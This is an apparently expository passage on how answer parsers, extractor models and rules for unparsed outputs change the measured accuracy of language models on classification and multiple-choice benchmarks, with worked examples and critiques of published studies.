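The strict parser searched for "THREAT_TYPE", the field name used in the training data, but the model wrote "Threat Type:". The search ignored capitalization but required an underscore where the model had put a space. In the formula, m is 1 and f is 0, so measured accuracy is 0 however good the model is. The severity field has a one-word name, so the strict parser could read it.

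The severity score did not change, which shows that nothing else in the scoring broke. Garware and Zisad conclude that the field name alone caused the 76-point difference. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the tolerant parser also merges detailed answers into broader categories, such as "SQL injection - union" into SQL injection. A parser that corrected only the field name might have scored less than 76%.

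The merging step may also have introduced errors. With the tolerant parser, the model got all four items wrong in each of three categories (reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing) and every item right in the other ten. Garware and Zisad attribute this to the similarity of these attacks in the logs. But missing entries in the list used to merge categories could produce the same pattern, and the raw outputs would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

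The choice of parser also changes the measured gap between the small model and a large one. Claude Sonnet scored 88% on the same items without fine-tuning, so its lead over the small model was 12 points with the tolerant parser and 88 points with the strict one.

### A correction without a clear cause

Partial failures are harder to diagnose. Dwivedi and Soni, whose notation for parsers appeared earlier, asked five models to sort 200 articles from AG News into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. They noticed that Llama 3.3 70B had many unparsed outputs, and replaced their parser. These are the results for that model:

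| Demonstrations | Unparsed, old parser | Unparsed, new parser | Macro F1, old parser | Macro F1, new parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 2.0% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five demonstrations, switching to the new parser tripled the model's measured F1. The switch also changed the answer to the study's main question, how the number of demonstrations affects performance, because the worst result moved from five demonstrations to two.

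The details in Dwivedi and Soni's paper do not support their explanation that demonstrations led the model to write full sentences, in which the old parser could not find the label. They print the old parser's code, which is a substring search that ignores capitalization. Their example of an output it missed is a sentence that opens with "Based on the article provided" and ends with "World" in bold type. The printed code would have found "World".

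The example also seems too long to be a real output from the experiment. Dwivedi and Soni limited outputs to 20 tokens, but the example has 19 words, two commas and a colon before the label "World". The model would have stopped before reaching the label, so no parser could have recovered the answer.

The two parsers, as printed, can hardly differ in how many outputs they leave unparsed. The new one searches for the label words as whole words, so for World, Sports and Business it finds nothing that a substring search would miss. Its only additional matches are variant spellings such as "Science & Technology". With five demonstrations, it recovered 148 of the 200 outputs, but only 51 of the articles were about science or technology. If all 148 had named that category, at least 97 would have been wrong, making an F1 of 0.785 impossible.

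The printed code therefore can't be the full explanation. Dwivedi and Soni mention exact matching when they discuss the failed example, so the original run may have compared the whole output with each label. Alternatively, they may have regenerated the outputs with different settings. The study shows how much correcting the scoring can change a published score, but it doesn't establish what was wrong.

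### When the error differs between conditions

In the AG News results, the parse failure rate with the old parser rose from 19.5% to 76% as the prompt changed. If the share of correct answers that the parser marks wrong also varies by prompt, one prompt can look better than another when the model does equally well with both. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.60 under two templates and the parser never marks a wrong answer correct, but it marks 20% of correct answers wrong with the first template and 5% with the second. The measured accuracies are 0.48 and 0.57, an apparent gain of 9 percentage points.

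*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studied how models behave when prompts or answers use compressed language. On science and technology questions from MMLU, the parser could read only 49% of Gemma 4 E4B's answers in the baseline condition. Compression raised that share by 38.7 points, and raised GPT-4o's by 16.8 points. Unparsed outputs counted as errors, so some of the accuracy gain from compression came from shorter answers being easier to parse.

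The researchers decided not to report such gains where the baseline parse rate was below 95%, as it was in 45 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition they examined. The lowest rate was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet on CommonsenseQA.

Parser errors can also differ between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined Kaggle's scoring code for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The code treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros after it. In German, "1.000" normally means one thousand, so the code would turn a correct answer of 1.000 into 1. A model could seem worse at mathematics in German than in English because of how Germans write numbers. The researchers instead took the last number in the response, as Belitsky and colleagues did. They found that this worked better, though it can still pick the wrong number.

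### Wrong extraction, right mark

A parser can misread an answer without affecting the accuracy score. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct option is C and the model chooses D, after remarking that "(A) is not the answer". The parser extracts A instead of D, but the score is the same because both are wrong.

Yu and colleagues measured both kinds of success. They collected outputs from models released in 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, and recorded which answer, if any, each output gave. GPT-4 labeled the 26,900 training examples twice, and people checked all the mathematics questions and any other examples where the two labels differed. People labeled the two test sets, which have 4,961 and 4,482 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned 19 small models, called xFinder, to extract answers. Each model receives the question, the possible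 answers and the output, but not the correct answer.

The table shows results on the second test set, whose tasks did not appear in the training data. The first figure is the percentage of outputs from which the method correctly extracted the answer, and the figure in parentheses is the percentage it correctly judged right or wrong. OpenCompass is another testing library, whose parser covered only two of the four task types.

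| | Option letters | Short texts | Category labels | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | 65.9 (81.2) | 74.8 (91.5) | 83.8 (97.5) | 20.9 (58.1) |
| OpenCompass | 77.5 (87.4) | – | – | 68.1 (91.3) |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 (97.8) | 93.4 (97.6) | 92.8 (96.3) | 92.3 (99.7) |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5 (97.5) | 94.3 (96.9) | 95.4 (97.3) | 95.5 (99.7) |

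xFinder extracted answers far more reliably than the regular expressions of the time. But for category labels, which are the ordinary kind of text classification, the harness judged correctness slightly better than either extractor model, although it misread or missed 16% of the answers.

The share of misjudged outputs, am + (1 − a)f, is an upper limit on the size of the bias. The harness misjudged 2.5% of the outputs with category labels, so its parser could have shifted their measured accuracy by at most 2.5 points. For outputs with option letters, the limit was almost 19 points.

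Extraction errors matter more when the evaluator needs to know which wrong label the model chose. Macro F1, for example, counts a wrong answer against the category the parser assigns to it, so misreading one wrong label as another can change the score.

The harness did not do poorly in mathematics with every model and dataset. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% with the harness's parser, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with the parser from a third library, UltraEval. With xFinder, the score was 80.2%.

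### Agreement with human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how the prompt affects each method of parsing answers. They ran eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. One only asked for the correct answer. Another asked the model to reason first and then end with "Answer:" and a letter, and a third asked for only that final line. The fourth included five demonstrations.

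Four annotators then read 1,000 of the outputs, 250 for each prompt, and recorded which option the model had chosen or that it gave no valid answer. They did not see the correct answers. All four read the same 200 outputs so the researchers could measure how well the annotators agreed.

The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

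If the four letters are equally common, two readers who guess will agree 25% of the time. A kappa of 0.907 then corresponds to agreement on about 93% of outputs. The table gives kappa multiplied by 100:

| Agreement with human readers | Question only | Reason first | Answer line only | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
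| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the model wrote only an answer line, 18 regular expressions agreed with the annotators almost as well as an extractor model with 8 billion parameters did. When the model reasoned first, every automatic method agreed less with the annotators, even though the prompt still asked for the same final line. The annotators' agreement with each other barely changed, so most of these outputs were not ambiguous to people.

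Token probabilities were the least reliable, especially when the prompt did not specify a format. The researchers did not use them with the reasoning prompt, because the first token comes before the reasoning.

### Does a strict format hold models back?

Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off. A strict format makes answers easy to parse, but it may stop a model from reasoning its way to a better one. Averaging their published results on MMLU-Redux over the eight models gives these accuracies, in percent:

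| Prompt | Regular expressions | xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Reason first | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Answer line only | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Demonstrations | 60.3 | 60.7 |

Reasoning seems to bring no benefit over a bare answer line when answers are parsed with regular expressions, but it adds 2.4 points when they are parsed with xFinder. The difference comes mostly from a few weaker models. With the reasoning prompt, Llama 3.2 1B scored 38.8% with regular expressions and 44.9% with xFinder, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75.2% and 75.8%. The weaker model evidently had a higher m, probably because it followed the requested format less often.

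xFinder's figure may be too high, however. The annotators found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 outputs with the reasoning prompt, compared with 5 of 250 with the answer line alone. If an extractor model assigned a letter to all of these and was right a quarter of the time by luck, it would add 2.9 points to the first score and 0.5 to the second. That alone would create a gap of 2.4 points. xFinder can return "no valid answer", so the real effect may be smaller, but the benefit of reasoning on this dataset is less certain than the table suggests.

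The trade-off was clearest in science and mathematics. When xFinder parsed the answers, the question-only prompt scored 2.5 points higher than the answer-line prompt on those subjects, compared with 1.7 points higher on all subjects. The prompts gave similar results in the humanities, where questions depend more on recall. Longer answers improved accuracy only up to a certain length. Increasing the text before the answer from about 100 to about 1,000 characters raised accuracy on MMLU-Redux by 0.6 points.

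Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict. The prompts with demonstrations had the highest average accuracy on MMLU-Redux and were easy to parse, although reasoning did better on ARC. Another option is to restrict only the last line. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared three instructions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Average accuracy was 38.0% when models had to give only the final line, 42.6% when they could answer in any form, and 44.3% when they could write freely but had to end with the final line. Requiring a fixed last line lowered accuracy only when the instruction also banned reasoning.

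### Extractors that supply their own answer

Molfese and colleagues found that xFinder and the annotators disagreed mainly because xFinder returned a letter for outputs with no valid answer. They built a test with 1,000 outputs whose reasoning supports one option but whose stated answer is another, and 1,000 outputs that present several options as correct. They generated the examples with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and checked them by hand.

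The larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory answers and 10.9% of the multiple answers as invalid. The smaller one flagged 0.6% and 0.9%.

The result for multiple answers is a clear failure, since the model didn't settle on a single option. The contradictory outputs are more debatable. One argues that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ends with "Answer: B. Africa". The annotators' rules classed this output as invalid, but an evaluator could reasonably count the last line as the answer and want the extractor to return B.

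Molfese and colleagues also suspected that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself instead of extracting the model's answer. To test this, they replaced the model's output with text that contained no answer, so xFinder should always have returned "no valid answer". One version listed the options and said that one of them was correct and easy to identify, without naming it. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model returned a letter for 58.9% of these texts, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, so about 40% of the texts were counted as right answers. On ARC, whose questions are easier, the same calculation gives about 56%.

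The smaller model seems to have been guessing, whereas the larger model could solve many of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, the smaller model returned a letter in 45.7% of cases, but only 29.3% of those letters were correct, not much better than the 25% expected by chance. With another version, which read "The correct option is:" followed by the whole list, it returned a letter in 96.9% of cases, and 23.1% of those letters were correct.

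Both behaviors raise f, so an extractor model can raise measured accuracy, whereas regular expressions usually lower it. Real outputs are rarely as empty as those in the test, so the effect on an actual score would be much smaller. It would be largest for models that often fail to answer, because the extractor would have more chances to supply an answer for them. Belitsky and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in small language models they tried as extractors, so they chose handwritten rules.

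## How should outputs with no usable answer be counted?

Some outputs contain no answer for any parser to find. The evaluator must still decide how to count them, and this decision can change which of two models scores higher. A sensible choice depends partly on why the label is missing.

### Why a label is missing

In these invented examples, a model has to sort news articles into A. World, B. Sports, C. Business or D. Science:

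| Reason | Example of an output | Where the fault usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Model |
| Irrelevance | A summary of the article | Model |
| Truncation | "The article describes a merger between" | Test, if the output limit is too low |
| Conflicting answers | "Business. No, World. Business." | Model |
| Letter and text disagree | "C. Sports" | Model |
| Hedge | "It depends on the reader." | Model, or test if the item is ambiguous |
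| Parser gap | "The third option." | Parser |
| No correct option | "None of these", for a recipe | Test |

The last column is only a first guess. A summary is a reasonable continuation unless the prompt asked for a category, in which case it is the model's failure. An answer may be cut off because the model wrote too much or because the evaluator allowed too few tokens. Molfese and colleagues' annotators found several of these cases, and telling them apart often takes a human reader.

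Replies that contain conflicting answers need a written scoring rule. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had language models sort the text of scanned pages into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and resume. In one part of the study, they took the last label if a model revised its answer, but treated a reply that hedged between two labels as unparsed. If a model repeated itself until it reached the output limit, they accepted a label only if it made up at least 90% of the repetitions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, handled revisions differently, leaving out of the score two replies in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an answer and then corrected it.

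A mismatch between letter and text is easy to overlook, because a parser that searches only for letters will read "C. Sports" as C even when Sports is a different option. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which had models assign security threats to categories, dealt with a similar conflict by treating outputs as invalid when the label contradicted the model's explanation.

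When an item has no correct option, a model that declines to choose is right. Larson and Leach tested this case with 2,909 pages that fit none of their 16 types, and added "none of the above" to the options. Mistral 7B more often rejected a page by inventing a label, such as "legal_document", than by choosing that option. Larson and Leach counted both as correct rejections, but an invented label counts as an error in their main test, where every page belongs to one of the types.

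Pressing a model for an answer can make it give more answers that the text doesn't support. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examined texts that don't contain the requested information, such as a person's occupation. The correct label for these is "cannot determine", even if the model learned in training that the person is an actor. Instructions that threatened the model with evaluation raised the rate of unsupported answers by 8.7 points, and instructions that rewarded specific answers raised it by 12.4 points.

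Some results are missing because of technical failures, which don't measure a model's ability to classify. AusClinBench lost three results to timeouts and one to a limit on requests. Inspect treats such failures differently from unreadable answers, which it marks incorrect. UK AISI gives the example of four items: one correct, one incorrect, one where the scoring code crashed, and one where the grading model gave no readable verdict. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the first two items. Inspect still marks an answer incorrect if its pattern should have matched the answer but didn't, because the software can't distinguish this case from an answer in the wrong format.

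### Six ways to count them

Suppose two models classify 1,000 items into four categories. The parser finds a label in 900 of model A's outputs, and 720 of those labels are correct. It finds a label in all of model B's outputs, and 740 are correct.

| Treatment of unparsed outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 720 / 1,000 = 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Exclude | 720 / 900 = 80.0% | 74.0% |
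| Guess at random (expected score) | (720 + 25) / 1,000 = 74.5% | 74.0% |

Model B leads by 2 points if the evaluator counts unparsed outputs as wrong, and model A leads by 6 if the evaluator excludes them. If the evaluator replaces them with random guesses, A leads by half a point on average, but it beats B only when more than 20 of the 100 guesses are right, which happens in about 85% of runs.

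**Counting them as wrong** keeps the same 1,000 items in every model's score. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) scored 31 models on 1,485 problems this way. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on those 115 by 26 points. Hakim's explanation is that large models make mistakes when they write too much.

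Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the parser had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. This good overall rate doesn't rule out a parsing effect in the main result. The 115 problems stood out because large models scored badly on them, so they would include any problems where the parser often missed those models' answers. The brief version also asked for a letter, while the ordinary multiple-choice template gave only the question followed by "Answer:". Some of the 26 points may therefore come from the brief version's answers being easier to parse. A separate extraction rate for each template would show how many points.

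**Excluding unusable outputs** measures accuracy only on the items that received a label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excluded 1.51% of its outputs and published the share of valid outputs for each model. Without that share, a reader can't tell a good classifier from one that answers only easy items. Exclusion also means that models are scored on different items, unless the evaluator drops an item for all of them. Larson and Leach applied the same rule to a comparison of three prompts, removing every page where any prompt had produced an unparsed reply. Mistral 7B gained about 3 points with each prompt, but the removal didn't change which prompt scored higher in any comparison.

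**Replacing an unusable output with a random option** gives the model chance-level credit on average. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe this as the usual fallback in multiple-choice tests. They instead prompt for the full text of an option and use a sentence-similarity model to find the closest match. They needed a random option only once on MMLU-Pro, across all models and option orders.

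This figure is so low partly because the method applies another fallback first. If its patterns find no answer, it picks the option most similar to the output's last sentence. It did this for 17% of the outputs from one DeepSeek model, and some of those sentences may not have contained an answer.

An evaluator can also give each unusable output the expected score of a random guess instead of drawing a guess, which removes the randomness. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) scored each invalid output as 0.25 because its unusual prompts might have confused the models. It also reports the results with invalid outputs counted as wrong, and describes both choices as valid.

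**Assigning a default class** favors whichever class the evaluator picks. Larson and Leach tested models on pages that fit no category and counted unparsed replies as "not rejected", which was always wrong for those pages. This was the cautious choice for measuring how well models detect such pages. The opposite default would have raised Mistral 7B's best result from 20.1% to 27.6%.

**Asking again** helps only if the second answer can differ from the first. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested whether language models can infer people's race from their names. They set the models to choose the most probable token each time. When they repeated 200 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, every label stayed the same, so repeating the question would not have supplied the missing labels.

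With a different prompt that presented the task as academic research, Haiku labeled 82% of a sample of 200 voters, up from 50%. Its accuracy on the labeled voters fell from 80% to 61%, but the share of all voters it labeled correctly rose from about 40% to 50%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about a third of the additional ones were correct.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) accepts prompt changes that reduce refusals when the aim is to find the upper limit of a model's ability, provided the evaluator documents each change. In a comparison between models, each should get the same number of attempts. A more limited option is to show the model its own output and ask only which label it meant, though the model may change its answer.

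**Reporting them as a separate outcome** means the evaluator doesn't have to choose how to score them. The evaluator gives the numbers of correct, incorrect and missing answers (720, 180 and 100 for model A), ideally with the reasons for the missing ones. Readers can then calculate the score under any of the other rules, but they have no single figure for ranking the models.

### Coverage and bounds

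Coverage is the share of items that receive a label. If N is the number of items, P the number parsed and C the number correct, then

C / N = (P / N) × (C / P)

When unparsed outputs count as wrong, accuracy equals coverage (the share of outputs that were parsed) times accuracy among parsed outputs. For model A, this is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Any two of these figures give the third, so readers can convert between the two accuracy scores if a paper reports coverage.

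Accuracy can be much higher among labeled voters than among all voters. In the main voter test, Haiku labeled 50.5% of 17,998 North Carolina voters and got 89.3% of those right, the highest accuracy among labeled voters of any single tool in the comparison. But it correctly labeled only 45.1% of all voters (0.505 × 0.893), the lowest share in the comparison. pyethnicity, a specialized program that labels every name, correctly labeled 78.5%. On the voters that both labeled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate than Haiku (90.0% against 89.3%), so Haiku's apparent advantage came from which voters it labeled.

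It is also possible to calculate limits on the score without assuming anything about the missing answers. If all 100 of model A's missing answers would have been wrong, its accuracy is 720 / 1,000 = 72%. If all of them would have been right, it is 820 / 1,000 = 82%. In general,

C / N ≤ accuracy ≤ (C + N − P) / N

The bounds differ by (N − P) / N, which is the parse failure rate. They don't account for labels that the parser misread.

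Model B's 74% falls between the bounds on A's accuracy, so these data don't show which model classifies better. A is ahead if more than 20 of its 100 missing answers would have been right. Excluding those answers is equivalent to assuming that 80 of them would have been right, because A got 80% of the rest right.

Reading the 100 outputs can narrow the bounds. Suppose 60 contain a clear answer that the parser missed, 45 of these answers are correct, and the other 40 outputs contain no answer. A's accuracy is then between (720 + 45) / 1,000 = 76.5% and (720 + 45 + 40) / 1,000 = 80.5%, and is higher than B's in either case.

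*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) points out that such bounds hold under minimal assumptions but can be wide when much of the data is missing. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), one of 21 model runs gave a valid label for only 57.7% of the items, so its bounds would be 42 points apart. The researchers left that run out of their later analyses. The other 20 runs each gave valid labels for at least 94.8% of the items.

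When few answers are missing, the choice of rule matters much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared counting unparsed verdicts as positive, counting them as negative, and excluding them. The error rate changed by less than 2 points for five of the seven models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two. But even a few missing answers can matter in a small test. Counting parse failures as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score on part of AusClinBench from 82.2% to 81.0%.

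### When missing answers cluster in one class

Excluding unparsed outputs does not bias measured accuracy if they are a random sample of all outputs. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random, and *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) explains that dropping the incomplete cases then leaves the results unbiased. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts request limits and safety refusals in this category. That is plausible for request limits, which don't depend on an item's content, but safety refusals usually do.

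Suppose a test includes 500 offensive posts. The model refuses to classify 100 of them, labels 350 as offensive and labels the other 50 as inoffensive. Recall, the share of offensive posts that it identifies, is 350 / 500 = 70% if the refusals count as misses and 350 / 400 = 87.5% if the evaluator excludes them.

If half the posts were offensive, and the model labeled every inoffensive post but gave no usable answer for 20% of the offensive ones, the overall parse failure rate would be 10%. That figure would not show that all the failures were on offensive posts. Assigning unusable outputs to a default class would not solve the problem. Recall on offensive posts would stay at 70% if the default were "inoffensive" but rise to 90% if it were "offensive", without any improvement in the model.

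The more useful recall figure depends on what happens to posts without a label. If a website publishes them, users will see 150 of the 500 offensive posts, so 70% describes the filter accurately. If moderators review every unlabeled post, only the 50 misclassified posts go unchecked, but the moderators have 100 posts to read.

In the voter study, Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Its labels were correct for 67.2% of the Black voters it labeled, which is 16.8% of all Black voters. Counting the missing labels as misses lowered F1 for this group from 0.79 to 0.29.

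Missing answers can also cluster within a class, and coverage rates for each class won't reveal this. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. In the sample, White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues calculated that unlabeled voters accounted for 4.4 of those 6.0 years and wrong labels for the rest.

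### Is following the format part of the task?

One argument for counting unparsed outputs as wrong is that no one can use them. For example, software that forwards customer messages to departments can't forward a message without a label, however well the model understood it. Counting them as wrong also stops a model from raising its score by skipping hard items. *TIPS* (2026), which tests methods for detecting unclear questions, counts empty, unfinished and contradictory answers as errors, and reports the share of valid answers separately.

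The opposing view is that a classification test should measure only classification. Larson and Leach count unparsed replies as errors, but acknowledge that this mixes accuracy with the ability to follow instructions. The effect differs greatly between models. For Mistral 7B, at least one of their three prompts produced an unparsed reply on 2,771 of 38,377 pages, compared with 9 pages for gpt-oss-20b.

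*LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) estimates a model's true performance, without the effect of format-following, by dividing the measured score by the share of outputs in the required format. For model A, this gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 80%, the same as excluding the unparsed outputs. The estimate is reasonable if format errors are unrelated to item difficulty, but it will be too high if the model breaks the required format mainly on hard items.

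The case for counting format errors as wrong answers is strongest when the prompt states the format clearly and the parser accepts every answer that follows it. If the prompt never asks for a letter, a model that answers in words hasn't broken any instruction. The case is weaker when the format is easy to enforce. Some software can restrict a model's output to a list of permitted labels, so a model that scores badly only because it adds a sentence of explanation could still work well in practice. But if the model would otherwise have refused or hedged, the label it is forced to give may be no better than a guess.

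The International Network advises evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately, or at least to keep them from distorting the main result. This advice supports reporting coverage and accuracy among parsed items alongside the combined score. A study can also use different rules for different measurements. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts unreadable answers as wrong when it measures ordinary accuracy. When it removes the correct option to test whether models will abstain, it tracks unreadable answers separately, because they are neither a choice nor an abstention.

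## Is prompt sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

When a model's measured accuracy falls under a new template, either the model gives more wrong answers or the scorer marks more correct answers wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring explains most of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. Instruction-tuned models are trained on many phrasings of the same request, so they found it odd that a paraphrase should cause these models to make errors. They suspected rigid scoring methods, which compare token probabilities or match the output against a fixed form.

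The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks are multiple choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The other three require free-form answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each benchmark had 12 templates, written with help from GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates differ in their wording, in whether letters or numbers mark the options, and in their instructions for stating the answer.

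As an alternative to rigid scoring, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

Under rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge instead gave almost the same result.

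The paper also states that Gemma 2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, or 17 points, which can't be right. Twelve values with range R have the smallest standard deviation, R/√24 or about 0.2R, when one value lies at each end and the other ten lie at the midpoint, so a range of 17 points implies a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit, so 0.17 may be a misprint for 0.017.

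The judge also made the order of the models more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of templates. It is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order, and with four models, swapping two neighbors lowers it to 0.8. These are the averages, with the same models in both columns:

| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | Judge |
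|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59. The improvement is largest on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal when the judge scored the answers. Including the three commercial models raises the GPQA correlation to 0.90, probably because they are well ahead of the open models and rarely change places with them.

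On MATH, rule-based scoring was as stable as the judge. The scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether two are mathematically equivalent, so it can accept 1/2 for 0.5. This result supports Hua and colleagues' argument, since it suggests that carefully written rules avoid the instability that careless ones cause. It also means an evaluator doesn't always need a judge.

### Two changes at once

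In the multiple-choice comparison, Hua and colleagues changed both the kind of answer and the method of reading it, so the results don't show which change stabilized the scores. The rigid scoring used token probabilities, while the judge read text that the model had generated. Applying regular expressions to the same generated text would have separated the two effects. If that had also brought Gemma 2's standard deviation down to about a point, the judge would have added little.

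Token probabilities may have done so badly because of the answer formats in the templates. One template asks the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and four others number the options instead of lettering them. The paper doesn't specify which strings the program compared. If it compared the probabilities of the letters A to D directly after the prompt, it did so when the model was about to write "I" or "2". Gemma 2's lowest score was 25%, which is what random guessing would give.

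Token probabilities can be the more stable method, as Seleznyov and colleagues found for Gemma 2 9B with prompts whose two demonstrations showed the model where the label belongs. Stability seems to depend on whether the template leads the model to put its answer where the scorer looks for it.

*Look at the Text* made small changes to the questions and compared how much models' answers varied when read from the first token and from the written answer. It measured variation as entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. With typos in the question, the entropy for Llama 2 7B was 0.63 for first tokens and 0.40 for written answers. For Gemma 7B, which usually began its reply with "Answer", the figures were 0.60 and 0.40. For Mistral 7B, whose first tokens mostly matched its written answers, they were 0.32 and 0.34.

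Switching to written answers removed about a third of the variation in two of these models and none in the third. A fine-tuned classifier parsed the written answers almost without error, so parsing errors can't explain much of the remaining variation. However, these models are old, and typos change the question as well as the prompt.

### Stable averages and changing answers

A judge that accepted every answer would also produce a standard deviation of zero, so Hua and colleagues had to show that their judge's verdicts were correct. They took 50 questions from each benchmark and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. Three students marked each of the 600 answers per benchmark as right or wrong. Cohen's kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge's was 0.92 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students' agreement with each other was only slightly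 higher there (0.69 on a similar measure).

The students' verdicts also show how often the same question was right under one template and wrong under another:

| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates | Template's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 19% |

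The last column is not in the paper but follows from its figures. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well the 12 templates agree on which questions the model gets right. This kappa converts directly into the prompt's share of the variance, as Romanou and colleagues defined it:

template's share = (11/12) × (1 − κ)

For GPQA, κ is 0.67, so the share is 30%.

Hua and colleagues take these results as further evidence that templates barely affect correctness. That is fair for ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2 is right about 90% of the time and few answers change, but hard to accept for GPQA, where 24 of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. The model wasn't simply guessing, since the other 26 questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and a model that guessed afresh each time would get such consistent results on only about 3% of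 four-option questions. People read the answers and the model always chose the most probable token, so the changes came from the model's response to the template, not from a rigid parser or random sampling.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of instability in a larger study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, which tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They paraphrased the questions instead of the surrounding template, and used a language model and a separate entailment classifier to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. The models again chose the most probable token at each step.

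Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but many individual results changed. In the table, a mismatch is a question whose result under the original wording differs from the majority result across all wordings. A conflict is a question that received at least two different results across its wordings.

| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Change under majority vote, in points | Mismatches | Conflicts |
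|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | −2.4 | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |

The first row is the clearest example of offsetting errors. Accuracy did not change, although the result changed for almost a quarter of the questions. Some of those changes may be between a wrong answer and no attempt, because the grading on the factual benchmarks distinguished wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt.

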